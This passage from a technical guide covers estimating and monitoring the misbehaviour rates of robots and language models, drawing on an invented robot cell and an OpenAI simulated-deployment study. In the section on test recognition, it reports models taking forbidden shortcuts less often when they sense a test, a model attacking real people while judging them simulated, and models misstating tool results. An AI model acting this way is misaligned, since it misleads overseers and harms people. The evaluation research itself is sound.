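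The weighting works only if the current program sometimes takes the actions that the new one would take, with known probabilities, so it suits controllers that choose partly at random. The invented cell's vision network always gives the same output for a given image. The old recordings therefore don't show what the arm would have done next if a retrained network had reported a hand in a different place.

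## Checking forecasts against what happens after release

Engineers run few real trials before release, and they arrange them so that nobody can get hurt. After release, the system's owners can count events over far more cycles or conversations and compare the counts with the rates they forecast from simulation. This comparison is the only direct test of whether the forecasts are calibrated.

### What to settle before release

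The test is fair only if nobody can adjust the forecast after seeing the result. Before release, the engineers should write down each event's forecast rate and interval, the software version the forecast applies to, the period over which they will count events, and the formula they will use to score the forecast. If they add a safeguard because a forecast is worrying, they have changed the system and need a new forecast.

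The detector has to stay the same too, because a new one can change the count even when the system's behaviour hasn't changed. In the invented customer-service model, 0.25% of conversations contain a data leak and the grader flags 0.50%. If the developers switched to a grader with a third as many false alarms, the flagged share would fall to 0.30%, and they might mistake the drop for an improvement in a new model.

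Misbehavior is harder to detect in the invented robot cell. Its simulated detector compares true positions, which nobody knows in a factory, and the vision network's output doesn't show which hands it missed. The engineers need a separate instrument, such as a laser scanner above the bench, and should check its labels against precise position measurements in trials with a dummy hand.

Forecasts from simulation also need a simple baseline for comparison, usually the assumption that the rate will be the same as in the previous version. Many rates change little from one version to the next, so a forecast can come close to the observed rate without containing any information about the new version. Simulation is worthwhile only if it predicts the rate better than this baseline, which requires no simulation.

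### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the detector finds K events in N units of use, and the forecast rate was p. The log likelihood of the forecast is

K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to those outcomes. On average, no forecast scores higher than the true rate. In the invented cell, suppose the previous network had a rate of 0.10%, simulation gave 0.165% for its replacement, and the first 10,000 cycles contain 20 risk events. The log likelihood is 3.5 higher for the simulation's forecast, so the observed outcomes were e^3.5, or about 34, times as likely under it as under "same rate as before".

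When engineers add up log likelihoods over several kinds of event, the common ones dominate the total. Forecasting half the true rate lowers the total 100 times as much for an event at 300 per 100,000 as for one at 3 per 100,000. For rare events, a tenfold overestimate also lowers it nearly five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, although the underestimate is usually more dangerous.

Multiplicative error is the larger of p/r and r/p, where p is the forecast rate and r is the observed rate, so forecasts of half and twice the observed rate both have an error of 2. It gives rare and common events equal weight, but it is noisy when counts are small. For example, if a forecast implies one event and three happen by chance, the error is 3.

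A third check is interval coverage. If the engineers publish many 95% intervals, about 95% of the observed rates should fall inside them. Each interval must allow for both chance in the observed count and uncertainty about θ. The cell's interval for θ ran from 0.13% to 0.20%, but 3,000 real cycles at 0.165% would typically contain 1 to 10 events, which is a rate of 0.03% to 0.33%. An observed rate of 0.3% would therefore be compatible with the forecast. Very wide intervals can achieve good coverage without being useful, so the engineers should report the widths too.

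### Why one rare event settles little

Suppose the forecast for a later version of the invented cell is one risk event in 100,000 cycles, and exactly one occurs in the first 100,000. The probability of that outcome is 37% if the forecast is right, 15% if the true rate is three times as high, and 9% if the true rate is a tenth as high. This result favours the forecast slightly but rules out neither alternative.

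To have an 80% chance of noticing that the true rate is double the forecast, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the engineers need a period in which they expect about nine events. For this cell, that means 900,000 cycles, or 625 days of continuous operation.

Pooling forecasts can help when there are many kinds of event. If a developer forecasts 20 kinds of misbehaviour and expects half an event of each, the expected total is ten. If the forecasts were right, a total of 25 or more would have a probability below 1 in 10,000, so the developer could conclude that they were too low overall, but couldn't tell which ones. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. And if all 20 forecasts come from the same simulator, one fault in it can make them all wrong, so they aren't 20 independent tests.

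Whatever scoring formula is used with pooled forecasts, the events common enough to check may differ in kind from the severe ones that matter most. Good forecasts for events that happen one time in a thousand are encouraging, but they don't show that the same method works for events that happen one time in ten million.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

In July 2026, OpenAI published a large test of such forecasts, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers start from real conversations with an earlier model. They choose a user's message at random, keep the conversation up to and including that message, and have the new model write the next response. A grader model checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind is the share of responses that show it. To test the forecast after release,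 a grader with the same instructions labels real responses from the new model.

The method takes its operational profile from users' real conversations, so nobody has to guess how often people ask about medicine or paste in homework. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. It left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to the remaining traffic from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data.

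The rates are based on what the grader flags and aren't corrected for its errors. A grader with a constant bias would shift the forecast and the observed rate in the same direction, so the two could agree even if both were wrong. Agreement therefore shows only that the team can predict its own measurements.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the correlation would be just as high if every forecast were ten times too low. Much of it also comes from the large differences between categories, since fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as support for extremism. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the "same rate as before" forecast.

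Predicting the direction of change is harder to do by luck. The team compared simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the categories that both methods cover, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5 times. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt. Across all tracked categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

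However, nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5. When the smaller changes are included, the gap narrows to 20 of 27 for simulation and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

The failure share on Challenging Prompts is a campaign failure share, and such shares predict rates poorly. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence, but in only 14 of every 100,000 real responses. It failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, but real responses had failures of this kind at a rate of 11.4 per 100,000. The team tried to convert the shares into rates by fitting a straight line to their logarithms for three earlier models. For non-violent crime, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the observed rate.

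### Where the forecasts failed

"Same rate as before" was much harder to beat. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in responses per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
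| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Simulation had a higher log likelihood than the previous-rate forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log likelihood over all 20 was slightly worse. The median multiplicative error was about 1.5 for both. These results don't support Williams and colleagues' prediction that simulation would do better.

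A few categories largely determine that average. Simulation gained a lot on invented tool results, which had tripled, but lost slightly more on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, simulation would come out ahead on average. It did at first come out ahead, because the team had miscopied the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Since one entry can reverse the overall result, that result is weak evidence for or against simulation.

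When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the previous rate in 8 of 11 categories, compared with only 3 of 9 when it changed less. The previous rate is hard to beat after a small change because it is already close to the new one. Simulation is therefore most useful as a warning that a rate is about to change.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as if it had searched. The simulated forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, which would have meant the behaviour nearly disappeared, but the rate roughly tripled. The forecast was about 21 times too low, while assuming no change in the rate would have given an estimate only about 3 times too low.

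Intervals that allowed only for sampling error would also have failed. With about 200,000 simulated responses, the forecast for fabricated facts has a standard error of about 8 per 100,000, but it differed from the observed rate by 195 per 100,000. A rough calculation from the published rates and sample sizes suggests that such 95% intervals would have contained about 11 of the 20 observed rates, compared with about 19 for a calibrated method.

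The forecasts in the main analysis were also made after the release, so OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results could not have influenced either set. The March forecasts weren't clearly more accurate than either alternative. The April forecasts were more accurate than the rates derived from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and the probability of an average advantage this large by chance was 4.7%. The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts rates after seeing the outcomes.

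### Splitting the error between environment and traffic

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because users send different messages to the new model. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real traffic. Any difference between those results and the observed rates comes from the environment, while any difference from the original forecast comes from the traffic.

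The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel. If the environment halves the estimated rate and the older traffic multiplies it by 1.8, the forecast is only 10% too low, even though both errors are large.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated responses and the software that serves users, and says it has since fixed this.

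The split needs the new model's real traffic, so it comes too late for the release decision. But developers can run the current model on its own traffic at any time and compare the simulated rate with the known real one. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0, so the simulation was already a third too low before GPT-5.4 existed. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two models' simulated rates gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's observed rate of 63.4 than the forecast of 36.5 was. This adjustment would have helped in only about half of the nine categories with published figures, so developers would have to test it on new releases before relying on it.

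Traffic also affects the rates. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one release and the next. Changes to the system's standing instructions explain some of this variation. The team drew its openings from a long period and now thinks openings from the most recent weeks might have given better predictions.

The team also examined whether simulation can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated review of simulated responses would have found it before release, but that review was only done later. For GPT-5.4, a review of about 700,000 real responses found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The team takes this to rule out any new kind more common than about 2.9 per 100,000, because at that rate the expected number of cases is 20 and the chance of seeing fewer than 10 is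 about 0.5%. This conclusion assumes that the review never misses a kind that occurs ten times or more, and the only evidence for that is that it worked for calculator hacking.

### Simulated tools and public conversations

Many models now do more than write replies. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and one task can involve hundreds of these steps. Developers can't let an unreleased model repeat the steps on live systems, because it might cause the harm they want to forecast. They also can't easily rebuild every system as it was when the task was first run.

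Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To test the simulation on coding work by OpenAI's own staff, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the extra material and in 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

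A simulation can pass this test and still give the wrong failure rate, because every continuation could look real even if the simulation leaves out a rare tool error that triggers misbehaviour. A more relevant result is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in its real coding work and when rerun on that traffic with simulated tools. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 by the same method but no observed rates to compare them with.

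Because people outside the company don't have its users' conversations, the team repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average multiplicative error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. Without the reasoning, the error for the deceptive kinds of misbehaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to tell a common problem from a rare one, but could seldom show that a rate had risen by half.

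### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike the robot cell's vision network, may respond differently when the conversation looks like a test, so its misbehaviour rate in testing may differ from its rate in use.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by giving GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each was a test or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic. Many of the tests were recognisable from exam-like questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real transcripts mislabelled as tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Simulated deployments were labelled as tests at a rate close to that of real traffic, within a factor of 2.6.

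The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, warned in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

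AISI's 96% and OpenAI's 98.9 to 100% measure different things. AISI's figure describes what the tested model did unprompted. OpenAI had a separate copy of the model classify finished transcripts, which shows whether a model can recognise a test when prompted. The closest figures in OpenAI's study are the shares of alignment tests in which GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, which were 1.2% in one group and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real traffic. Even these are not quite comparable with AISI's figure, because considering the possibility of a test is weaker than concluding that there is one.

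The effect on an estimate depends on how much behaviour changes. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, R the misbehaviour rate in those runs and U the rate in the others. The test then measures

aR + (1 − a)U

Suppose the invented customer-service model leaks data in 0.05% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 0.30% of the rest. If it classifies 96% of test runs correctly, the rate measured in testing is 0.06%. If it also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, the rate after release is about 0.29%, nearly five times as high.

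Tests can also overestimate misbehavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Success rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

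A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 found that the model misbehaved less when it recognised a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested a single environment and calls the work very tentative. The finding is more consistent with the OpenAI result than it first appears, because the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

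Developers therefore need to measure how much awareness of a test changes a model's behavior and in which direction, and a recognition rate alone provides neither. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the safety report for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous. Running the same scenarios with and without the clues that reveal a test would help show which.

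Discarding the runs in which the model suspects a test would probably change the mix of requests, since an extreme request is itself a clue. The suspicion can also be wrong. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation, the model's reasoning frequently treated its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. A rule that discarded such runs could therefore have excluded a real attack. They recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

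### Simulation as a screen at Nubank

Some developers use simulation only to find out which version of a system is better, and measure the actual rate in a live trial. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at the digital bank Nubank, whose customer-service agent handles card deliveries and replacements. Language models simulate both the customers and the responses of the bank's internal systems. A new version that does well enough in simulation moves to a live A/B test, in which some customers get the new version and others get the old one.

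The team tested the simulator on four versions of the agent that had already served customers, scoring 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.74, which is weak evidence because four pairs of unrelated scores would have a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time. A simpler simulator, without the detailed planning of customers and scenarios, ranked the version that did best in real use last.

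The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. This difference has little effect on a ranking of versions if long messages affect every version equally, but it means the failure rate in simulation can't be taken as the real rate.

The bank used simulation to develop a successor to the card-delivery agent. In a live test, the successor raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points compared with the older agent. This doesn't test the simulator's forecast, because the simulations compared different versions of the successor with one another, not with the older agent.

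In a second round, the team tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one based on the open model Qwen3.5. In simulation, it failed to retrieve information correctly in 35.2% of conversations, against 2.4% for the existing model, and the team revised its instructions before the live test. In the live test, the share of customers who needed no human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

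Versions rejected in screening never reach customers, so nobody learns how many of them would have done well. The version with the best of 29 noisy scores probably benefited from some luck, so its advantage will tend to be smaller in use than in simulation. Alcobaça and colleagues use the live test to resolve small or ambiguous differences. They also note that simulated tools can't reveal faults in the bank's real systems, such as slow responses or unintended changes to an account.

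### Watching the rate in use

A forecast that is right in the first month can become wrong later, as lamps age or users find new purposes for a chat service. Checking the count every week with an ordinary significance test would eventually raise a false alarm, for the same reason that repeated testing can let a bad system pass before release.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) turns the betting method for real trials into a monitor that signals when a risk exceeds its limit. The monitor controls the false alarm rate and needs few assumptions about how conditions may change.

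For the invented cell, suppose the risk model allows a rate of 0.2% and the engineers want to detect a rise to 0.6%. The gambler again starts with 1 unit, this time betting that the rate has risen. Each risk event multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and each clean cycle multiplies it by 0.994/0.998, a loss of about 0.4%. While the rate stays at or below 0.2%, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the engineers raise the alarm if it does.

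If cheaper lamps push the rate to 0.93% from the first day, the alarm takes about 480 cycles on average, or one eight-hour shift. At 0.6% it takes about 1,150 cycles. At 0.3% the gambler's wealth typically shrinks and the alarm may never sound, even though the rate is 50% above the limit. Spreading the bets over several possible rates would catch smaller rises but slow the response to large ones.

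A long good period also delays the detection of later problems. After 10,000 cycles at exactly 0.2%, the gambler typically has less than a ten-millionth of the original unit. If the lamps then deteriorate, the wealth takes about 3,400 cycles to reach 20, or seven shifts instead of one. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy that amounts to resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Because these resets continue indefinitely, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the engineers choose how often they can accept one. Raising the threshold to 100,000 guarantees an average of at least 100,000 cycles between false alarms, and the monitor still detects the bad lamps within about 1,850 cycles.

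An alarm means the current rate is too high, but the long-run forecast may still be right. If a lamp fails for a whole shift, 85% of cycles produce a risk event and the alarm sounds after about four. The engineers should stop the arm, but the forecast may already have allowed for one such shift in a thousand. They can check their log of light levels to see whether dark shifts have become more common. If so, and the failure rate within each group is unchanged, they can reweight the existing runs to get a new forecast. If the rate within a group has risen, then the component, the people or the surroundings have changed in a way the simulator doesn't represent, and the old runs no longer apply.

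The detector in a language model's monitor can get worse even if nobody changes it. Many detectors look for signs of deception in the model's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties such detectors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, the detector finds fewer events even when misbehaviour is as common as before, and a monitor that looks only for increases raises no alert. Developers should therefore investigate unexplained falls as well as rises, and regularly test the detector on known examples of misbehaviour from the current model to measure how many it still catches.

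## Putting the estimates into the risk model and revising the list of hazards

The simulated runs supply the likelihoods that a risk model needs to rank hazards. A figure such as 0.165% soon loses its value if it is entered in the model on its own, because within a year someone will have retrained the network or changed the lamps, and nobody will remember whether the figure was per cycle or per hour.

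### What to record with each likelihood

A usable entry for dark cycles in the robot cell, whose figures are all invented, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk event | Part of the person is closer to the moving arm than the protective distance |
| Unit of use | One work cycle |
| Conditions | Light below 100 lux |
| Share of real use | 0.1% (10 of 10,000 logged cycles), 95% interval 0.05% to 0.18% |
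| Conditional failure probability | 85% (170 of 200 runs), 95% interval 79% to 90% |
| Choice of runs | Random draws from the operational profile within this group |
| Versions | Vision network, controller, simulator and detector |
| Evidence on the simulation gap | 50 paired trials in the dark without a disagreement |

The entry lists the share of real use and the conditional failure probability separately because they go out of date at different times. New lamps change the share, and a new version of the network changes the conditional probability.

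Each estimate needs the right unit because a risk model combines rates with probabilities. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For a brief situation, such as a car cutting in, the method multiplies the number of such situations per hour by the probability that the system reacts wrongly. For a lasting one, such as following a truck, it multiplies the share of driving time the situation takes up by the number of failures per hour. Both calculations give a rate per hour.

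Some entries will have no simulated runs to support them. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests borrowing data from similar technology, such as older warehouse robots, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure until real data are available. The risk model should label such a figure as borrowed, since the probability of the extreme failure comes from expert judgement.

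### From a risk event to a contact

A breach of the protective distance doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Suppose the cell also has an emergency stop, which halts the arm when an optical sensor detects something almost touching the arm. The sensor relies partly on the bench lights. If the stop fails during a risk event, the arm hits the person. The stop fails in 0.1% of risk events when the bench is lit and in 5% when it is dark. The cell runs 200,000 cycles a year.

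An event tree starts from a situation and branches wherever things can go well or badly. Engineers multiply the probabilities along each path to get the frequency of its outcome. The paths that end in a contact are:

| Conditions | Cycles a year | Risk events a year | Chance that the stop fails | Contacts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 200 | 170 | 5% | 8.5 |
| Hand partly hidden | 4,000 | 120 | 0.1% | 0.12 |
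| Ordinary | 195,800 | 39 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| All | 200,000 | 329 | | 8.7 |

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses similar branches for a self-driving car. When a road hazard appears, such as the car ahead braking, the perception system detects it in time, detects it late or misses it. The hazard then either passes or ends in an accident, and an accident can happen even after timely detection.

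This model is more elaborate than an event tree because the car keeps moving between eight states and spends a random time in each. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection, going faster than 15 metres a second, and having to brake. The model lets the team calculate the chance of an accident over a long period of mixed driving, but it needs more data. There are 56 possible transitions between the states, and the team estimated the rate of one of them from only two observed cases.

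A fault tree works backward from a harmful outcome to the combinations of causes that can produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and engineers can add their probabilities if all of them are small.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, draw a fault tree for a car that fails to brake properly behind a stationary vehicle. In the tree, this happens if the car loses track of the vehicle for too long or underestimates its own speed. They treat these causes as rare and independent, so the probability of the failure is roughly the sum of the probabilities of the two causes.

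Missing a vehicle in one camera or laser frame does no harm, so a learned detector's single-frame misses can't be entered directly in such a tree. Czarnecki and Kuwajima ran real driving software in a simulator and hid a stationary vehicle from it for a set number of consecutive frames, with 100 runs for each number. The car never collided after 23 missed frames, collided in 17% of runs after 24, and always collided after 27. The event to enter in the tree is therefore at least 24 misses during the 56 frames the car takes to stop. They propose estimating the probability of this event separately for each combination of vehicle type, road and weather, then weighting the results by how often each combination occurs.

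The assumption of independence may fail in bad weather. Snow can hide the vehicle ahead and also make the car's wheels slip under braking, which makes a sensor that counts wheel turns underestimate the speed.

### When one condition causes two failures

The robot cell shows how much such an assumption can matter. A simple fault tree for a contact has one AND gate, which joins "risk event" and "emergency stop fails". The cell has 329 risk events a year. Averaged over all cycles, the stop's failure probability is

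(0.001 × 0.05) + (0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00105

and multiplying the two gives 0.35 contacts a year. The correct figure, from multiplying within each group, is 8.7, or 25 times as many.

Darkness is a common cause, a condition that makes several failures more likely at once. The average of 0.105% gives dark cycles almost no weight because there are so few of them. But the stop is needed only during risk events, and more than half of those happen in the dark. Averaged over risk events, the stop fails 2.6% of the time.

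Testing the stop under typical conditions wouldn't reveal the problem. A thousand tests spread over ordinary working days would include about one in the dark, and the observed failure rate would probably be close to 0.1%.

A system's design can also introduce common causes. Two sensors may share a power supply, or two networks may share training data. Werling and colleagues describe training the networks for a car's camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) on separate data sets to make simultaneous failures less likely. Dependence can also make failures coincide less often. If the cell's emergency stop used an infrared sensor that worked best in the dark, multiplying the averages would overstate the number of contacts.

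### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network makes the shared condition an explicit part of the model. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it directly. Each quantity has a table or formula for its probability, given the quantities whose arrows point to it. In the cell's network, arrows run from the condition group to both the risk event and the failure of the stop, so

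P(contact) = Σ P(group) × P(risk event | group) × P(stop fails | group)

This is the calculation in the table of contacts. A network is more useful when there are dozens of conditions and some influence others.

Leaving out an arrow amounts to assuming independence. Werling and colleagues give an illustrative example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect them. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. With a uniform prior, their failure probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is

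p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, the engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as many encounters.

The saving disappears if the sensors share a weakness. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from its background. If this makes both miss the pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, the braking system fails at least nine times as often as calculated, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters contain no such case.

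The main example is a stationary vehicle that sticks out into the lane. The network includes the car's speed, the position and type of the other vehicle, the distance at which each sensor detects it, the braking error, the collision speed and the injury. Speed affects several of these, because a faster car tends to detect the obstacle later, needs more room to stop and hits harder.

Werling and colleagues use a copula for measurements such as speed and distance. A copula is a function that describes how quantities vary together, separately from the distribution of each one. Perrier applies the same technique to failures that spread through a chain of business processes when software with a learned component takes over one of the processes.

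### Carrying the uncertainty through

The 8.7 contacts a year come from several estimates, each with its own uncertainty. Engineers can combine them by sampling:

1. Draw a plausible value for every input from its posterior distribution, including the share of dark cycles and the stop's failure probabilities.
2. Calculate the number of contacts a year from those values.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

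If the cell's stop failed in 5 of 100 tests in the dark, the interval is roughly 3 to 23 contacts a year. Multiplying the upper ends of the separate intervals would give about 37, which is too pessimistic because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. Each input should be drawn only once per round, so that if the dark share appears in several branches of a tree, they all use the same value.

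Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the ten dark cycles in the log and the five failures of the stop. The simulated runs contribute very little, so adding more of them would hardly narrow the interval. Testing the stop 500 times in the dark would narrow it to about 4 to 17, if the failure rate stayed the same.

An interval from a simulation of the whole network may cover much less than this. In the blocked-lane example, Werling and colleagues drew 100,000 encounters and estimated a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000, plus or minus 1.1. That margin covers only the chance variation in the draws, not uncertainty about the probabilities in the network, such as how often each sensor fails.

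### Four ways the results change the list of hazards

**Estimating likelihoods can change the ranking of hazards.** Most failures in the cell's search campaign happened in the dark, but when the results were weighted by how common each condition is, partly hidden hands looked like the main danger. Fresh random runs then put darkness slightly ahead. The gap is much larger when contacts are counted, with 8.5 a year in the dark and 0.12 with a partly hidden hand. Werling and colleagues observe that reducing the risk by 10% in the most dangerous scenario can do more good than reducing it by 90% in a harmless one. In the cell, 10% fewer contacts in the dark would prevent 0.85 a year, while 90% fewer contacts with a partly hidden hand would prevent 0.11.

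**A rule can split one situation into two.** A decision tree trained on the search runs split hidden-hand cycles at a reaching speed of 1.2 metres a second. Suppose fresh runs on each side of that threshold give a failure probability of 40% for fast reaches, which make up 4% of hidden-hand cycles, and 1.5% for slower ones. That would mean about 64 risk events a year from 160 fast reaches and 58 from 3,840 slower ones. The engineers can then replace "hand partly hidden" with two situations with different remedies. A slower working pace would reduce the number of fast reaches, while the slower reaches may need a second camera. In the RiskML proposal, Adigun and colleagues likewise suggest better lighting when a rule involves darkness, and retraining the network on new examples when a rule describes a more complicated combination.

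**A failure that fits no recorded event can be added to the list of hazards.** In one simulation by Adigun and colleagues, a faster conveyor belt brought the arm too close to the operator's hand, which was the event they were looking for, but it also made an object fall off the end of the belt. A detector that checks only distances would miss the fall, so someone has to watch a sample of the runs, including those that passed. Similarly, an audit of simulated conversations can uncover new kinds of misbehaviour in a language model.

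Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, compared the hazards found by simulation with those found using a formal model, a simplified description of a system's possible states and events. They designed two robot workstations with deliberate safety flaws and no learned component. In the simpler one, both methods found the same 22 dangerous sequences of actions, and simulation found one more. In the more complex one, both found the same 44, and simulation found another 11. In some of those 11, a worker bending over the workpiece pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The formal model lacked the detail to represent this. It also raised 39 false alarms, mostly because it divided the workspace too coarsely.

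**A safeguard can change the operational profile.** Suppose the cell's engineers add an interlock that keeps the arm still until the bench is properly lit. Dark cycles then become ordinary ones, and

θ = (0.02 × 0.03) + (0.98 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.0008

The failure probability falls by about half, from 0.165% to 0.080%. This is a much smaller drop than one would expect from the search campaign's raw counts alone, in which 82% of the failures were dark. The number of contacts falls by 98%, from 8.7 to 0.16 a year, because the interlock also removes the conditions in which the emergency stop is weak.

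These figures hold only if the interlock works perfectly. If it misses 1% of dark cycles at random, it allows another 0.085 contacts a year. If its light sensor shares a fuse with the lamps, it may fail almost every time the lamps do. The interlock can also create a new hazard, because a person may reach in to finish the job by hand while the arm is waiting. The interlock therefore needs its own entries in the risk model.

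Werling and colleagues changed the conditions in a similar way. Their blocked-lane example gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, compared with 0.15 for human drivers across all situations. Speed was the main cause, but lowering the system's top speed would have made the system available too rarely. In data from customers' cars, the intruding vehicles came from slow traffic in the next lane. They therefore limited how much faster the car may go than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, which makes the dangerous encounters slower.

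### Estimating how much remains unseen

When new kinds of failure keep turning up, engineers need to know how likely the next run is to show another. A formula that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War, and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives an estimate. If n random runs include f₁ failure types that occurred exactly once, then

P(next run shows an unseen failure type) ≈ f₁/n

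The argument relies on symmetry: since the runs are random, any of them could have come last. The last run shows a new failure type exactly when no other run shows that type. On average, the chance of this is the share of runs that contain a failure type seen only once.

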